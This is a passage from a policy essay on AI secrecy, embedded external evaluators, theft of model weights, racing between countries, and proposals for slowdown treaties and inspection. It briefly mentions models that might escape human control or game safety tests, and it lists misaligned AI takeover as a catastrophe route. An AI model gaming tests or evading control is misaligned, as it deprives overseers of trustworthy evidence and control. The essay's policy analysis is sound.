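Secrecy can also prevent researchers elsewhere from helping with safety work. The level 4 measures include a review of what employees publish, which could delay alignment papers that reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

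Stronger security makes a company's claims about safety hard to check. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on the tests. She argues that nobody can develop good safety standards from opaque judgements, so a company's assurance that it has checked its models is not enough.

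### Access for outside assessors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to get some outside scrutiny without publishing their secrets. They let assessors work inside their companies, see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this in September, on the grounds that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

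Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

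With this kind of access, outsiders can reach findings they could not have reached alone. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators read a private version of the report and other internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

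OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two arrangements.

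| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can remove information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models and training data | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
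| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; nothing about models used only inside the company |

Altman promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

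Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a significant restriction. A thief may want these models most, and Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so some people besides the company's managers will see them, but other researchers will not.

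Thieves can also reach a developer's secrets through its assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Assessors who work on the developer's premises and devices have less reason to keep confidential material on their own systems.

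Six extra people matter little in a company where 2,000 employees know the secrets. At level 5, where Dean expects about 100 people to know them, six more would add 6% to the group. A rule against working in more than one protected area would also make it hard for Apollo Research to follow a model from training through testing to internal use, as it plans to do at OpenAI. A developer at that level would have to make an exception for its assessors or let each of them see only part of that process.

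## When a shorter lead need not mean less safety

A leader can lose part of its lead without losing time for safety if its rival depends on it for progress, if the lead was itself dangerous, or if an agreement restrains both sides. Theft usually still harms the leader, but sometimes less than the number of months lost would suggest.

### A rival that mostly copies

A rival that gets most of its progress from the leader slows down when the leader does. The Plan C roadmap considers a world in which American companies act together but guard their secrets badly, and most of China's progress comes from leaks. Slowing down early would then take almost nothing from the companies' lead, because China would have less to copy. The roadmap suggests that they could go only as fast as China would go by itself, which would give them more time at each stage of development and might mean they never need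 a full pause.

The online essay *America First* asks whether this would make a treaty unnecessary. It points out a tension between two common claims, sometimes made by the same people: that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, and that Chinese developers have advanced by copying American models. A rival that can only copy may catch up with the leader but cannot overtake it.

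Suppose the foreign rival in the running example could advance at only half the leader's full speed on its own, but copies each of the leader's advances seven months later. A law keeps the domestic rival from advancing faster than the leader. The leader could reach a dangerous level of capability with 12 more months of work at full speed.

| | Leader reaches the dangerous level | Rival reaches it |
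|---|---|---|
| Copying continues, leader at full speed | After 12 months | After 19 months |
| Copying continues, leader at half speed | After 24 months | After 31 months |
| No copying, leader at full speed | After 12 months | After 38 months |
| No copying, leader at half speed | After 24 months | After 38 months |

If the copying continues, the leader can slow to half speed and still arrive seven months before the rival. Both countries gain a year. But theft still takes away seven months, because without it the rival would need 38 months instead of 31. Copying lets the rival make its first seven months' worth of progress in seven months, whereas its own research would take 14.

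Theft also limits when the leader can use its extra time for safety. If it kept its secrets and worked at full speed for a year, it would make 12 months' worth of progress while the rival made six, adding six months' worth to its advantage. It could then stop just short of the dangerous level and work on safety for 26 months before the rival caught up. If the rival could copy its work, the leader would have only seven months at that point. It would have to use the rest of its extra time earlier, when its AI systems were less useful for safety research.

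The plan also depends on knowing how fast the rival could go alone. If the rival could go at three quarters of the leader's full speed, it would catch up with a leader that had slowed to half speed after 21 months, before either reached the dangerous level. The leader might notice from released models that the gap was closing and speed up again, but it could miss progress that the rival kept private.

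Estimates of how much China depends on copying are rough. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could extend a lead of about eight months by about seven more. If that is right, copying is very important, but the industry has an interest in a high figure.

Better security would not end all copying either. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe how a leader helps its followers advance just by showing what works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach could work. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, stay secret for decades. They think AI is different because its ideas spread through papers, online services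 and people who change jobs.

The rival may not stay dependent. If it steals a model that can automate AI research, its unaided speed will rise, and matching that speed will no longer slow progress much. The roadmap's idea therefore works best before there is an automated researcher to steal.

### Racing for a lead that may not last

Leaks can also weaken the reason for racing, which is the belief that the first country to build AGI (AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task) could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, partly because a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Domination might also require a very large lead, which is hard to build when others can copy.

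They set out the choice as a table of payoffs. The version below shows what one country gets, first as supporters of racing see it and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone.

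Even after these changes, racing is never worse than holding back. Both choices give a country 3 if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion therefore also depends on their claim, which they defend, that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If racing makes the rival certain to race too, the country gets 1 by racing. If it holds back and the rival races with probability p, it gets 3(1 − p) on average, which is better as long as p is below two thirds. With the original payoffs, p would have to be below one third. These thresholds are illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

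On this reasoning, a country that can't keep its secrets has less to gain from racing, though the thief may have more to gain because it can keep up by using the leader's research.

### The dangers of a long lead

A country that is far ahead may provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to stop each other from building superintelligence. A state that tried to build it would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that sabotage is cheaper than trying to win the race and less likely to fail.

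If states think this way, a rival that is only a few months behind has less reason to attack than one that expects to lose for good. A rival that can steal the leader's model also has an alternative to destroying it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might provide more time, but not permanently, because better chips and methods would eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. Deterrence could also become less stable as security improves. If spies and hackers can no longer get into a project, its rivals can threaten it only with missiles, which they might fire because they misjudge what a data centre is doing. Level 5 security would protect the lead from theft but could make this problem worse.

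However, a smaller gap is not clearly safer. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a researcher at METR, warns that a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming advantage if AI progress accelerated steeply enough. Two nearly level countries might each fear that the other was about to pull far ahead, and they would have little time to talk.

A long lead could also concentrate power within the leading country. IFP describes a company that automates its research and keeps its best models for internal use. As the gap between those models and public ones grew, the company could gain economic power, or an advantage in cyberattacks and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but takes them seriously.

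The same can happen between countries. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a co-author of AI 2027, gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. The American economy multiplies by 2.5 every year and the Chinese one by 2, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one is about nine times what it was at the start.

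Theft would limit this kind of dominance by giving the technology to one other government, but it would not give the public of either country more control. People who fear a Chinese victory more than an American monopoly would consider the theft a loss. Laws, outside assessors and published research could spread power more widely than theft does.

The leader may also use a long lead to keep going, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4 without waiting another six months. Solving alignment could itself encourage a leader to continue too soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

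1. Misaligned AI takes over.
2. A person or group uses aligned AI to seize power.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
4. Repeated disruption weakens society until it collapses.
5. People gradually hand control to AI systems because competition pushes them to.

By itself, technical alignment work removes only the first danger, although aligned AI might help with the others. Addressing those depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and are harder when companies keep their research secret.

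Because of these dangers, it matters how a leader uses its time, but theft is still not a good remedy. A leader that would have paused to do alignment research loses that chance when a less careful rival catches up.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the argument about leads makes the danger worse by treating AI as a contest between nations. Arbel and Tokson say a race needs a finish line, and AI competition has none unless the winner uses its advantage to disable the loser permanently. They describe a security dilemma in which each country invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and both end up less safe. Calling this a race also gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

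Aschenbrenner's critics have made a related historical argument, drawing on Nathan Sears's work on how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. Sears found that great powers tended to fail when they treated such a threat mainly as a matter of national security. On this view, Aschenbrenner's call for secrecy and a national effort could help bring about the close race he wants to avoid.

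Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers published the weights of many advanced models. Some of this was still true in late 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But developers can compete hard without a national programme, and the agencies that accused Chinese companies of mass distillation described a contest already under way.

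The critique is strongest against policies that provoke a rival without protecting anything. Stronger security for model weights threatens China less than a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Countries can also treat AI as a security matter and still cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while they were enemies, because they saw their weapons as a security matter.

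### Proposals to slow down together

If an agreement held back every important rival, the leader would not need a lead in order to slow down. The July 2026 petition by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for preparations for such an agreement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

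The statement, as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some signatories wanted to go further. Axios quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to slow down.

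IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and suggests a definition. Experts would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what threshold. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and chips to safety research, protection against misuse, or products based on existing models. With pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

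Amodei proposed a more detailed plan in September 2026. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. He also described three possible agreements with countries such as China, in order of difficulty:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
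2. Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly run by a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared this to treaties that limited the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. His earlier essays took a different view, that the democracies' lead made a slowdown possible. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that in December he doubted a complete joint halt could last and preferred broader measures, including export controls on chips and limits on distillation.

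The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker than either proposal. Gan describes it as a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. It says only that lawmakers may later want to make these steps compulsory.

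Gan's invented scenario of three competing companies suggests what such promises could achieve. When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety.

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| All three race, but spend 25% of their computing power on safety | 54% |
| One almost stops capability research, and the others respond | 57% |
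| All three almost stop capability research under a common rule | 6% |

When one company almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, but the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. More spending on safety helps, but the companies still gain from going faster. At least among American companies, the figures support an agreement that limits speed, and the accord does not limit it.

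### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China described in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to work even if both sides try to cheat, since neither trusts the other.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories. They would then look for existing chips by checking customer records and searching for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go into data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. Companies would continue to train and sell models there, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raised together.

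In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold AI at about the level of the most brilliant people. Developers would keep these systems in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment for years before anyone built something more capable.

Plan A would make stealing methods almost pointless, because everyone could see them. Anyone could read the training code and model designs, or run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Outsiders could look for dangers they had not thought to ask about and notice when a company broke the rules. The model weights would stay secret, and even researchers could not copy them. *Introducing Plan A* says the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades.

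The METR researcher points out that the plan would destroy most of the value of the companies' secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A leader that accepts this loses far more of its secrets than a spy could take, but unlike a victim of theft, it gets a limit on its rival in return.

Published methods would also help anyone who cheated. If China hid 1.5% of its chips in a secret project and methods kept improving threefold a year, the project could train a model that would take all of China's chips today in just under four years. Setting off an intelligence explosion would take much longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade, which is one reason the plan is temporary.

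Another reason is that treaties break down. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real procedure for deciding what to allow, although it explains in detail how governments would see what companies were doing with their chips.

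### What a lead adds to an agreement

Supporters of a long lead can reply that it makes a good agreement easier to reach. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage, and that tighter chip controls, less distillation and better protection of weights might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. *Introducing Plan A* gives some support to this view, since it predicts that China would accept a deal partly because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. If China caught up through theft, it would no longer have that reason to accept.

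But this leverage has limits, because the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting parity with China, and a president might prefer to keep going. Efforts to extend the lead could also convince China that the United States wants to dominate it, as in the security dilemma Arbel and Tokson describe.

A lead also protects against cheating. In Gan's example of a pause agreed between countries, monitoring is worthwhile only if each country has about 6.9 months to respond to cheating. If both countries in the running example pause and the foreign rival secretly resumes at full speed, the leader has seven months before the rival catches up, which is just enough. If theft had already cut the lead to three months, the same agreement would fail this test. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden models make the problem worse.

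Plan A gets its response time from the cheater's shortage of chips instead of from the leader's head start. That makes the lead less important, but only if inspectors can do their job. IFP describes several methods they could use:

- Devices that measure a data centre's power use to work out what kind of job its chips are doing.
- Spot checks that run a small part of the job again and compare the results.
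- AI inspectors that read confidential files, report only whether someone broke the agreement, and then erase what they have read.

None of these methods is ready. IFP says that barely 50 people work on them, even by some optimistic counts. Until they are ready, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking, so a spy who finds a hidden data centre could help an agreement survive. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for its audited data centres needs another one to two years, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. A leader that wanted to slow down before then would have to rely mainly on its lead.
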